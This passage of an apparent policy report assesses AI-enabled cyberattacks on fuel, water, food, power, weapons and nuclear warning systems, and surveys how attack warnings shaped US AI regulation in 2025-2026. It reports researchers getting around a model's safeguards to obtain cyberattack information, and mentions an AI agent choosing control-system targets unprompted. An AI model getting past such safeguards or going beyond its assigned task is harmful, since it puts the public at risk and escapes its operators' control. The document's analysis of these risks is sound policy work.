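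Thousands of petrol stations ran dry anyway, Hart Energy reported, as drivers who feared a long shutdown filled their tanks and jerry cans. If a tank lasts ten days and the average tank is half full, drivers who all fill up within two days will buy a week's supply of petrol, five days' worth to fill their tanks and two to replace what they burn in the meantime. Tanker trucks can't deliver petrol that fast even if the regional depots are full.

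The alternatives were also slow. Ships from Europe would have taken at least ten days to arrive, according to the IEA. Fuel moves through the pipeline at about five miles an hour, so a town 1,000 miles along it could wait eight days for new fuel after a restart. If the attackers had damaged pumps along the route, the reserves would have mattered much more.

### Water

A water tower keeps supplying homes by gravity after the pumps stop. The tower in Braham, Minnesota, usually holds enough water for two days, and during the July 2026 attacks, staff there restored a backup and restarted their plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026). In January 2024, an attack in Muleshoe, Texas, made a storage tank overflow for 30 to 45 minutes.

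Hammer reviewed the official record and writes that no cyberattack has caused contaminated water to reach an American tap. The boil-water notices during the 2026 attacks were precautions.

Poisoning many people is much harder than stopping a pump. Even if the plant's safeguards failed, the stored water would dilute the excess. If a plant added ten times the normal dose of a chemical for an hour, and that hour's water mixed evenly into a tower with two days' supply, the concentration in the tower would rise by about 19 per cent. Real mixing is uneven, and homes between the plant and the tower would get more concentrated doses, but an attacker would still have to maintain the overdose for many hours to reach a whole town.

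The best-known water-poisoning scare may not have been an attack. In February 2021 an operator at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for lye, which makes water less acidic, jump to more than 100 times its normal value. The operator reset it at once, and officials said the water would have taken at least a day to reach homes and would have been checked again on the way. The FBI later said it couldn't confirm that anyone had hacked the plant, and a former city manager blamed an employee's mistake.

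In another version of the scare, attackers raise the dose of disinfectant at a sewage plant. Hammer points out that treated sewage normally goes into a river. If a town reuses it, the water goes through a second full treatment before anyone drinks it.

But accidents show that a failed water system can kill. In 1993 a parasite got through a treatment plant in Milwaukee, making about 400,000 people ill and killing more than 50. In 2000 bacteria in the water of Walkerton, a Canadian town of about 5,000, killed seven people and made some 2,300 ill. People in both places drank the water for days before anyone warned them. An attacker would have to hide a dangerous failure from the staff for about as long to cause deaths on that scale.

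### Food

When one source of food is disrupted, there are many substitutes. Ransomware hit JBS, the world's largest meat company, at the end of May 2021 and closed all its American beef plants, which process about a fifth of the country's beef. JBS paid an $11 million ransom and reopened the plants within days. It said it had lost less than a day's production worldwide. Shoppers who couldn't find its beef could buy another company's, or chicken.

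United Natural Foods, the main supplier of Whole Foods, took its systems offline after a cyberattack in June 2025 and needed about three weeks to restore ordering. Some shops had empty shelves. The company estimated that it lost $350 million to $400 million in sales, roughly four days' revenue. The loss was severe for the company, but customers could go to other supermarkets.

Such failures spread because a few large firms do much of the processing and distribution, and because shops keep only a few days' stock of fresh food, since storing more costs money. The industry also depends on electricity for refrigeration. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, the Spanish meat industry estimated its losses at up to €190 million, partly because fridges failed, according to Insurance Journal's *Companies Count the Costs After Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025). That was probably more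 than the 2026 attack on French supermarket freezers cost, even though nobody had tampered with refrigeration controllers in the blackout. In a rich country, a food emergency seems more likely to start with a long loss of power or fuel than with an attack on a food company.

### When the power stays off

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 is a useful measure of what a very large cyberattack might do, although a cyberattack did not cause it. It cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal for about ten hours, in mild weather. Officials reported eight deaths, four of them from fires or carbon monoxide, which can result when people use candles, heaters and generators indoors.

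The full toll was probably higher. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, used death records from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died without the blackout. Over three days Spain had 167 more deaths than they predicted, with a 95 per cent interval of 28 to 300. Women over 84 accounted for more than half of the excess. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, had earlier estimated 147 excess deaths, but their interval included zero.

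Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess of deaths in Portugal, or in Spain over the whole week. Some very frail people may have died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have.

Estimates of the cost to Spain differ by a factor of four:

- CaixaBank, which studied card payments and cash withdrawals, put it at nearly €400 million (The Brussels Times' *Blackout cost Spain €400 million*, 2025).
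- The Spanish government gave a preliminary upper limit of €800 million (Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m*, 2025).
- The business lobby CEOE estimated €1.6 billion, or 0.1 per cent of the year's output, and noted that refineries might need a week or more to restart fully.

Even the highest figure is only about a third of one day's national output. Many people who couldn't buy or make things that day did so the next day.

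The winter storm that hit Texas in 2021 was far worse. It froze power plants and gas equipment just as demand for heating soared. Some power cuts then stopped equipment that supplied gas to power stations, which reduced the electricity supply further. The grid operator cut off more than 4.5 million homes to prevent a total collapse, which it later said had been minutes away. Water plants lost power, pipes burst, and about half the state's people had to boil their water.

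Most of the 246 people in the state's count died of cold. BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 deaths by comparing the number of people who died that week with the usual number. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the economic loss at $80 billion to $130 billion. An AI-enabled attack with those effects would far exceed the numerical thresholds in California's and New York's laws.

The two blackouts were similar in total person-hours without power. In Iberia, about 55 million people lost power for around ten hours, or 550 million person-hours. In Texas, about 12 million people lived in the 4.5 million homes that lost power. A University of Houston survey found that their outages averaged 42 hours, for a total of about 500 million person-hours. Yet the official death toll in Texas was 30 times higher, and the estimate of excess deaths was four times higher. Some Texans would have died in the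 storm even if the power had stayed on, but two days without heat in freezing weather is much more dangerous than ten hours without power in spring.

| Event | Cause | Who lost service | How long | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Attack | 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours | None known |
| Kyiv, 2016 | Attack | Parts of the city and region | Over an hour | None known |
| US fuel, 2021 | Attack | Drivers in several eastern states | 6 days, plus refilling | None known |
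| Lviv heating, 2024 | Attack | 600 households or 600 buildings | Up to 2 days | None known |
| Poland, 2025 | Attack | No customers | – | None known |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Grid failure | About 55 million people | About 10 hours | 8 reported; about 167 excess |
| Texas, 2021 | Winter storm | Over 4.5 million homes | Days | 246 reported; about 700 excess |

### A modelled attack on American generators

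In *Business Blackout* (2015), the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge estimated what a much larger cyberattack might cost. In their scenario, malware hides in the control rooms of power stations in the north-eastern United States, then makes 50 generators overload and burn out. Fifteen states and Washington, DC, lose power, affecting 93 million people. Power returns to some areas within a day, while others wait for weeks. The attack costs the American economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

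Lloyd's chose the scenario to test what insurers might have to pay, and called it improbable but technologically possible. The estimate is more than ten years old, and prices and the grid have changed since. But the lower figure, about $2,600 per person affected, is plausible for an outage of that length. The Dallas estimates for Texas are $2,700 to $4,500 per resident, though these include damage from the cold itself.

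Nearly all of the estimated cost depends on the assumption that the generators burn out. If the attackers only switched them off, engineers could probably restart most of them within days, and the cost would be closer to that of Spain's blackout, which was about €33 a person by the CEOE's estimate. No known cyberattack has destroyed a large generator on a working grid, although researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator in a 2007 test by sending it commands remotely.

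### One town, thirty towns and their water towers

Imagine a town of 5,000 people whose tower holds two days' water. Attackers stop its pumps and do nothing else. The number of person-days without water is

people × (days the pumps are off − days of stored water),

or zero if the storage outlasts the attack.

| Attack | People in the towns | Time without water | Person-days without water | Level of harm |
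|---|---|---|---|---|
| One town, 3 hours | 5,000 | None | 0 | Nuisance |
| 30 towns, 3 hours | 150,000 | None | 0 | Nuisance in each town |
| One town, 5 days | 5,000 | 3 days | 15,000 | Local disruption |
| 30 towns, 5 days | 150,000 | 3 days | 450,000 | Regional emergency |

In three hours a town uses about 6 per cent of the water in its tower, so an attack on 30 towns that lasted three hours would make national news but leave nobody without water. The harm grows when an attack outlasts the stored water, and the number of towns matters little until then. At a gallon of drinking water per person per day, one town without water needs one 5,000-gallon tanker truck a day, which a neighbouring county could probably lend. Thirty such towns need 30 trucks a day, along with water for hospitals, toilets and fire engines.

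Small changes in how long the reserve lasts make a large difference. If people halved their use as soon as the pumps stopped, the towers would last four days and the figure in the last row would fall from 450,000 person-days to 150,000. If the towers were only half full when the attack began, the figure would rise to 600,000.

It would be hard to keep the pumps off for five days in a town like Braham, which recovered in 90 minutes. But outages can last longer when many towns are hit at once, because, as Lee and Conway note, thousands of small American utilities share IT contractors. Suppose none of the towns can run its pumps by hand, each has two days of stored water, and the contractors can restore ten towns a day. With 30 towns, the work would take three days, and the last ten would be without water for up to a day. With 300 towns, it would take a month, and 280 of them would run dry.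 So if AI let attackers reach more towns, it could also lengthen the outages in towns that can't run their pumps by hand.

### What would make mass casualties plausible

A blackout that lasts for days in severe cold or heat is the most plausible way for a cyberattack on these sectors to kill hundreds of people. The Texas storm suggests that such a blackout could be that deadly, and the attackers in Poland struck in freezing weather. But there is no evidence that an attacker can keep power off for that long. The strongest evidence would be an attack, or a realistic test, that ruined large transformers or generators at several sites despite their protective equipment. Repeated attacks that undid each repair would also count, if staff working by hand couldn't restore supply between attacks.

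For poisoned water, the evidence would have to show that an attacker could maintain a dangerous dose, or keep treatment from working, for many hours while the limiters were on and staff were testing samples. Zhou and colleagues required only 30 seconds.

In 2017, malware reached the controllers of the independent safety system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Lee and Conway call it the first to target such systems directly "with lethal intent". The safety system shut the plant down and nobody died, but the attack was a serious warning because the attackers had got as far as the equipment meant to prevent an explosion or a release of toxic gas.

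Regulators could collect some of the most useful evidence without waiting for an attack, by asking every utility how many days of water or fuel it stores, how many spare transformers it can obtain, and when its staff last ran the system by hand for a full day. If most small water systems turned out to have less than a day's storage and nobody who could run the pumps manually, an attack on 30 towns would be much more dangerous than the one in this example.

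## Whether weapons systems and nuclear command are exposed

American military testers found serious security flaws in nearly every major new weapon they tested between 2012 and 2017, often with simple tools. But no attacker is publicly known to have used AI against a weapon or a nuclear command system, and no known public test comparable to PLCBench measures what AI models could do to one. The public evidence is much thinner than for water or power, although the worst outcome, a nuclear war started by mistake, would be far worse than any blackout.

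### Hard to reach and slow to repair

An attacker can buy the controller that runs a town's pumps and read its manual, but can't buy a missile's guidance computer to practise on, and much of that computer's design is secret. Militaries also keep many of their networks separate from the internet. The most dangerous actions require people as well. For example, the crew of an American missile launch centre must check that an order is genuine and then turn their keys together.

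The secrecy of weapon designs should hamper AI in particular. Claude had public manuals to study in Monterrey, and many of the agents in PLCBench failed on unfamiliar controllers. An AI model attacking a weapon would have to learn its design from stolen documents or by trial and error.

Keeping weapons off the internet protects them less than it seems to. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, listed other ways in to them in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). Staff carry data in on USB drives and discs, and radio and radar receivers take in outside signals. Some weapons connect to their manufacturers' networks, or to electrical systems that are on the internet. Many also run commercial or open-source software, whose flaws anyone can study. Ships may use industrial controllers for their engines and fire suppression, and officials told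 GAO that the offices buying weapons may not know which controllers they contain. The defence industry uses Siemens controllers too, according to the NSA advisory on them.

Security flaws in weapons systems are also slow to fix. One weapons programme was supposed to install security updates within 21 days, but fully testing an update could take months because a faulty one could bring down an aircraft. Some deployed weapons can be updated only when they return to certain bases.

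### What the testers did

In one test that GAO reviewed, a two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. A third took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens live and could manipulate the system.

The testers' methods were mostly basic. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and several weapons still used the default passwords of their commercial software. One programme had corrected only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, so the testers used the same flaws again.

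Operators often failed to notice when testers broke into their systems. One test team worked undetected for several weeks. On another system, the intrusion alarm was always red, so staff had learned to ignore it. When testers rebooted a third system, its operators didn't suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal.

Some officials in charge of the weapons called the tests unrealistic because the testers received more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the NSA replied that an enemy could spend months or years on a target, while most tests lasted days or weeks, and one team had just 41 hours. The testers also mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill and generally did not target industrial controllers. The reply is good if the attacker is a hostile state, but weaker if it is a criminal gang, which would struggle to get the same access.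 The weapons were still in development, so engineers may have fixed some flaws before the weapons entered service.

None of these testers needed AI, but AI could make attackers more persistent. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the office network in Zero Energy were cheap enough for an attacker to make many attempts. A weapon's own network would be harder to reach and less familiar, but the offices and contractors around it use ordinary computers.

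### What the Pentagon has fixed since

The Pentagon paid little attention to the cybersecurity of its weapons until about 2014. In 2018, GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably had a whole generation of weapons designed without adequate attention to cybersecurity.

GAO's follow-up, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), found that programmes were doing more testing and had better access to experts. But three of the five contracts GAO examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon signed them, and a contractor only has to deliver what the contract specifies. GAO asked the Army, Navy and Marine Corps to give their buyers guidance on writing such requirements. The Army did so in 2022. The Navy expects to finish its guidance, and to ensure that the Marines have theirs, by the end of fiscal 2028, more than seven years after GAO asked. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026),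 a July letter to the defence secretary, still lists the Navy's guidance as unfinished.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer of the largest weapons programmes completed cybersecurity assessments before important milestones than a year earlier. Among faster-track programmes, meant to take no more than five years, only four of 19 had completed or planned the recommended assessments on time, compared with three of 12 the year before. Two upgrades to the B-52 bomber, which can carry nuclear weapons, will each undergo two important cybersecurity tests only after production has started, when flaws are harder to fix.

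The Pentagon also wants weapons systems to use "zero trust" by 2035, meaning that each system checks every user and device, even those already inside its network (Breaking Defense, 2025). Most programmes in GAO's 2026 assessment had no zero trust strategy, and one reason they gave was that a weapon had no network connection. GAO had warned against much the same reasoning in 2018. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, gave another reason to doubt it when it reported that "relatively simple" attacks by radio had caused critical disruptions to missions in fiscal 2023.

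DOT&E has since shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its civilian posts cut from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 fast-track programmes. The total number it oversees fell from 265 to 173, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). GAO (2026) judged that the staff cuts limit the "depth and breadth" of DOT&E's oversight.

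New rules will take a long time to reach weapons in service. The largest programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, so a typical weapon begun after GAO's 2018 report won't be ready until after 2030. Most of the weapons that attackers could target by the end of 2029 were therefore begun before the reforms, though engineers can still fix some of their flaws.

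### From an intrusion to a nuclear crisis

Nuclear command depends on satellites, radars, computers and radio links to detect an attack, inform a country's leaders and carry their orders to the forces. Few analysts expect hackers to launch a missile, because the hackers would need to forge a valid order and get it past the crews and physical locks. The larger worry is that an intrusion could mislead or frighten a government into launching its own weapons.

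Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, raised this concern years before today's AI models. In a report summarised by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he warned of "uncertainty in the cyber foundations for nuclear command, control, and attack warning" and recommended discussing it with Russia and China. The danger develops in four steps:

1. An intruder gets into a warning or communications system, or into a network that supplies it with data.
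2. The intruder inserts false data, cuts a link, or is simply discovered there.
3. Leaders who are already in a crisis conclude that missiles are coming, or that an enemy is about to disarm them.
4. With only minutes to decide, they launch before they lose the ability to.

AI could help with the first step by finding flaws and getting through the ordinary networks around a command system. Science advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, worry that fast commercial innovation could undermine a modernisation programme focused on replacing Cold War weapons (NTI, 2025).

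An AI agent might also enter a warning system that its operator never meant to attack. An agent searching a military network for secrets could pick one out unprompted, as Claude did with the control systems in Monterrey, and a country that discovered the intrusion couldn't tell whether its purpose was spying or preparing an attack. In *Weapons of mass destruction*, a 2026 risk report, Wan warns that escalation is becoming less predictable as cyber operations, space systems, AI and disinformation converge.

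Nuclear warning systems have produced convincing false alarms by accident. In November 1979, a training simulation of a Soviet attack appeared on live screens at the American warning centre. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet system indicated, at its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm, as the Irregular Warfare Center recounts. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. An attacker trying to fool such officers would have to falsify data from several independent sensors consistently. AI might help fabricate the data, but the attacker would still need access to each sensor's network and knowledge of how it reports data.

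The third step depends heavily on the political situation. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in 10,000. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | Chance of an attack that night, before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| Crisis, but a second, equally good sensor shows nothing | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
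| Crisis, and hackers make false alarms ten times as common | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

Officers could safely doubt an alarm in calm times, but in a crisis the same alarm would look almost certainly real. A second sensor is the best protection against false alarms, so an intruder could do great harm by switching it off, without faking a missile attack. Leaders who knew that hackers can cause false alarms would be more sceptical, which could prevent a mistake. But a government that no longer trusted its warning system might also strike earlier in a crisis, for fear of missing a real attack.

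AI affects the last step mainly through speed. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute warns that if automated capabilities push leaders to react faster, the risk of miscalculation and error may rise (SIPRI, 2025). A missile fired from another continent takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and leaders have only part of that time to decide, so having even a few minutes less for checking matters.

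### AI inside nuclear systems

Much of the writing on AI and nuclear weapons concerns AI that militaries install in their own systems, which could fail without being attacked. An AI model that classifies satellite images might mistake sunlight for a launch, as Soviet software once did. A separate danger is that an attacker could use AI to break into a warning system, even one that contains no AI. The two dangers overlap if an attacker tampers with the data that a military's AI relies on.

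AI might also make false alarms rarer. In a report on AI and nuclear weapons, SIPRI says that AI can improve warning but adds vulnerabilities and could increase the risk of inadvertent escalation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a February 2026 roundtable where experts considered both how AI could reduce nuclear risks and the dangers of using it in command systems.

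So far militaries seem to use little AI in nuclear command. *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026), an article in The News on SIPRI's latest yearbook, says AI's role is believed to be limited to support work such as maintenance and monitoring, and notes growing uncertainty on the subject. If AI's role is that limited, the nearer danger is attackers using AI. But militaries are moving quickly to use AI elsewhere. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) says China's armed forces want to integrate language models across their command and intelligence networks.

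AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders would never surrender the most important decision of their lives to a machine or blindly follow its advice. It says this is why Joe Biden and Xi Jinping found it easy to agree that AI shouldn't decide on a nuclear launch. This is persuasive about the decision itself, but a leader with full authority can still act on false information. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* calls the agreement "only the starting point" and asks whether better data would reduce the risk or just speed up escalation. NTI likewise suggests that keeping a human "in the loop" may be necessary but not enough. Petrov could doubt his screen partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. An officer who sees only an AI's summary may have less information with which to question a warning.

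### What secrecy hides

GAO's 2018 report named no weapons and used a fictitious one as an illustration. GAO gave Congress the details in a classified briefing, so outsiders can't check whether engineers have repaired the flaws. Outsiders know even less about nuclear command. In June 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general finished an evaluation of whether the Pentagon could maintain command of its nuclear forces after a nuclear attack. The public page has the evaluation's title and a note that no redacted version is available.

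The government itself sometimes lacks the evidence, so secrecy doesn't explain every gap. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E had too little data to judge whether the US military's system for conducting cyber operations would withstand an attack. In fiscal 2019 it carried out special assessments of nuclear command and warned that its test teams were falling further behind hostile states (DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*). Even classified results may therefore understate what a capable attacker could do.

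Nearly all of this evidence is also American. Russia and China publish nothing comparable to GAO's audits, yet a false alarm in either country would be just as dangerous as one in the United States.

For water and power, investigators have recovered attackers' files, towns have reported failed pumps, and researchers have tested AI on controllers that anyone can buy. For weapons, the best public evidence is tests of unnamed systems that are at least nine years old, and for nuclear command it is mostly expert reasoning and a few Cold War accidents. That is enough to take the danger seriously, but not to estimate its probability. Secrecy could be hiding either serious flaws or good repairs. The Pentagon could reduce the uncertainty by publishing each year how many weapons its testers broke into and how long it took, without naming the weapons. It cleared similar facts for release in 2018.

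## How attack warnings have shaped AI regulation, and who gained

Warnings about AI-enabled attacks have changed American policy, but the companies that issued them have so far gained less than critics expected. In June 2026 the US government, fearing such attacks, restricted Anthropic's two most advanced models, two months after the company announced that an earlier model was too dangerous to release. Most other large developers had opposed safety laws in the previous two years, often arguing that rules would slow innovation.

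If attack warnings serve regulatory capture, the record should show leading AI companies supporting costly rules that are less expensive for them than for their competitors. It should also show smaller rivals, or developers of open-weight models, losing business or no longer releasing models because of those rules.

### Who backed the state laws

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) tracks the positions of large developers up to November 2025. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, but its entries are based mostly on the companies' public letters and statements. "Preemption" in this table means a federal law that overrides state laws.

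| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautious support after amendments | Supported | Supported the signed version | Opposed in 2025, but later said federal rules would be best |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public position | Supported the signed version | Supported |
| Google | Opposed | Its trade group opposed the bill unless amended | An industry group with ties to it opposed the bill | Called for federal leadership |
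| Meta | Opposed | No public position | Affiliated groups opposed the bill | Supported |
| xAI | Its chief executive, Elon Musk, supported it | No public position | No public position | No public position |

SB 1047 was the strictest of these bills, and three of the five companies opposed it. Anthropic cautiously supported it, but only after legislators made changes the company had asked for. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company wasn't certain, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

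Anthropic supported SB 53 more firmly, but by then the bill required much less of the company. *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the concessions legislators made to opponents. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the full set of duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also let developers withhold risk assessments of internally used models from the public.

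Most of these changes helped the largest developers, but the higher threshold helped their mid-sized rivals. The earlier draft would have applied the full requirements to a company with revenue of $300 million. Under the final law, that company must still report critical safety incidents, but it can publish a less detailed report on each of its largest models. Companies trying to burden smaller competitors would have wanted the threshold to stay low.

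In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul replaced the text of the state's RAISE Act with language almost identical to that of California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). City & State (2025) reported that legislators won back some of what she had removed. OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support for the law. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observed that matching California might spare large developers from having to follow two sets of rules.

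In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the act's Senate sponsor said it had passed despite "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". That is a politician's claim about opponents, but Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* traced at least $300,000 to one industry campaign group. This confirms that companies paid to fight the law, but not how much they spent in total.

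In a narrower version of the capture theory, which fits Anthropic better, a company gains from a law that requires what it already does, because its competitors have to catch up. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic already had one. But OpenAI had one too, and start-ups are exempt from that requirement. Any advantage would be over other very large companies that had done less, and it would be small because such a plan costs little to write.

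### Money on both sides

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections, through political committees that can raise unlimited sums.

The political committee Leading the Future wants a single, light federal framework instead of state rules. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. They and others gave it $125 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First Action, which supports stricter oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Meta started a separate committee, partly to counter state regulation, according to Gold's (2025) CNN report, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*.

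By its own account, the Public First network spent more than $63 million on the elections. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports a lower CNBC count, based on official filings up to 20 October, of about $39 million for groups that favour stronger safeguards and $34 million for Leading the Future. In both counts, the side that wanted more regulation spent slightly more.

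The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act, and a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost by 39 per cent to 35. OpenAI employees objected strongly to Brockman's part in the campaign, and he withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

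Of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed, 41 won in November, compared with ten of Public First's 17. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats, so its higher success rate is weak evidence of the money's effect. The network also spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he later supported state AI rules that its donors opposed.

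Anthropic's $40 million donation is some of the best evidence for the capture theory, since it shows a leading developer paying to promote regulation. That sum would cover the hypothetical $5 million yearly compliance cost for eight years. But a company that sincerely feared its own technology might spend the money too, so the donation isn't proof of a motive. Other AI investors and executives spent comparable sums to keep rules light. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the whole election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

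### The White House turns to testing

The clearest case of a company's warning changing national policy began in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

Until then, the Trump administration had been suspicious of such warnings. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring safety tests of powerful models. A month later, Vice President JD Vance suggested in Paris that companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors. Officials also pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

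Mythos led the White House to begin discussing a formal government review of new models before release, much like the one it had abolished. It also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to show their models to the government early. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive American networks, was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

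Anthropic had publicised a danger and the government had responded, as the capture theory predicts, but Anthropic was the first company to lose sales. The administration also had no obvious wish to do favours for the company, which the Pentagon had labelled a "supply-chain risk" in February after it refused to drop limits on the military's use of its models.

The new policy became Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. He nearly issued it in May but held it back over fears that it would obstruct innovation, according to lawyers interviewed for Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). To address industry concerns, the final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

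The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to share the model with other trusted partners.
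4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access.

All of this is voluntary, and that part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. The order also directs CISA to make defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate, easier for local utilities and rural hospitals to get.

Security agencies gained the most. They can see powerful models before almost anyone else, and the NSA's director decides which models qualify, using a test that outsiders can't examine. Large developers avoided a licensing requirement and gained a say in who gets early access. A small software company that isn't a trusted partner might have to wait while bigger competitors fix their products. That delay could be a real disadvantage, but a different one from being priced out of building AI models.

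### The block on Fable and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a select group of cyber defenders. The two were the same underlying model (Uren, 2026, *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, Lawfare). Fable had stricter safeguards, which passed risky requests to a weaker model, so anyone who could get around them all would have Mythos's hacking ability.

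Amazon researchers had used Fable to get information about how to carry out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article in Andrew Ng's newsletter. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the possibility of such a bypass with American officials. The next day the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who live in the United States or work for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

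Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Neither side has published enough for outsiders to judge who is right.

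On 26 June the government let more than 100 approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls, and users around the world regained access to Fable on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity and help develop standards for future models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

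According to Slaughter and May's interview, restrictions on Mythos remained for organisations outside the United States. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exporting Mythos or Fable no longer required a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Both could be right if Anthropic or the government still limited who could be a Mythos partner, but by means other than export law.

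Anthropic lost about three weeks of sales of its best public model. Uren, who thinks the company mishandled its dealings with the White House, advises it to "shut up about how dangerous its models are". Other developers may have gained some of its customers, but they also worried that the government would treat them the same way. OpenAI had to give officials a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July, according to Ng's newsletter.

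Users abroad lost access to the models and learned that an American official could cut them off overnight from a product they depended on, for reasons they weren't allowed to see. Some of these users were defending computer systems against attack, and security experts objected that the block kept the best tools from people repairing software. A foreign water company that used Fable to check its systems would have had to stop, but an attacker could have kept using an open-weight model.

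If anything, open-weight developers gained, because a foreign company worried about another block could turn to a model that nobody can withdraw. When Yann LeCun condemned the restriction, he also praised the openness of many Chinese models, TechCentral.ie reported. Uren (2026) argued on 26 June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had closed the gap with the best closed ones. That was too strong, since Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still put them four to six months behind in December. But even so short a lag limits what a government can achieve by restricting a closed model.

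One condition of the settlement could lead to regulatory capture. If Anthropic helps write the standards for future models, it could favour tests that its own models pass easily or safeguards it already has. Ng's newsletter expresses concern that government intervention could lead to only "a small number of models passing through". Ng has long opposed licensing and, as the newsletter discloses, sits on Amazon's board, but the concern is reasonable. There is no public evidence yet of such capture.

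### The September accord

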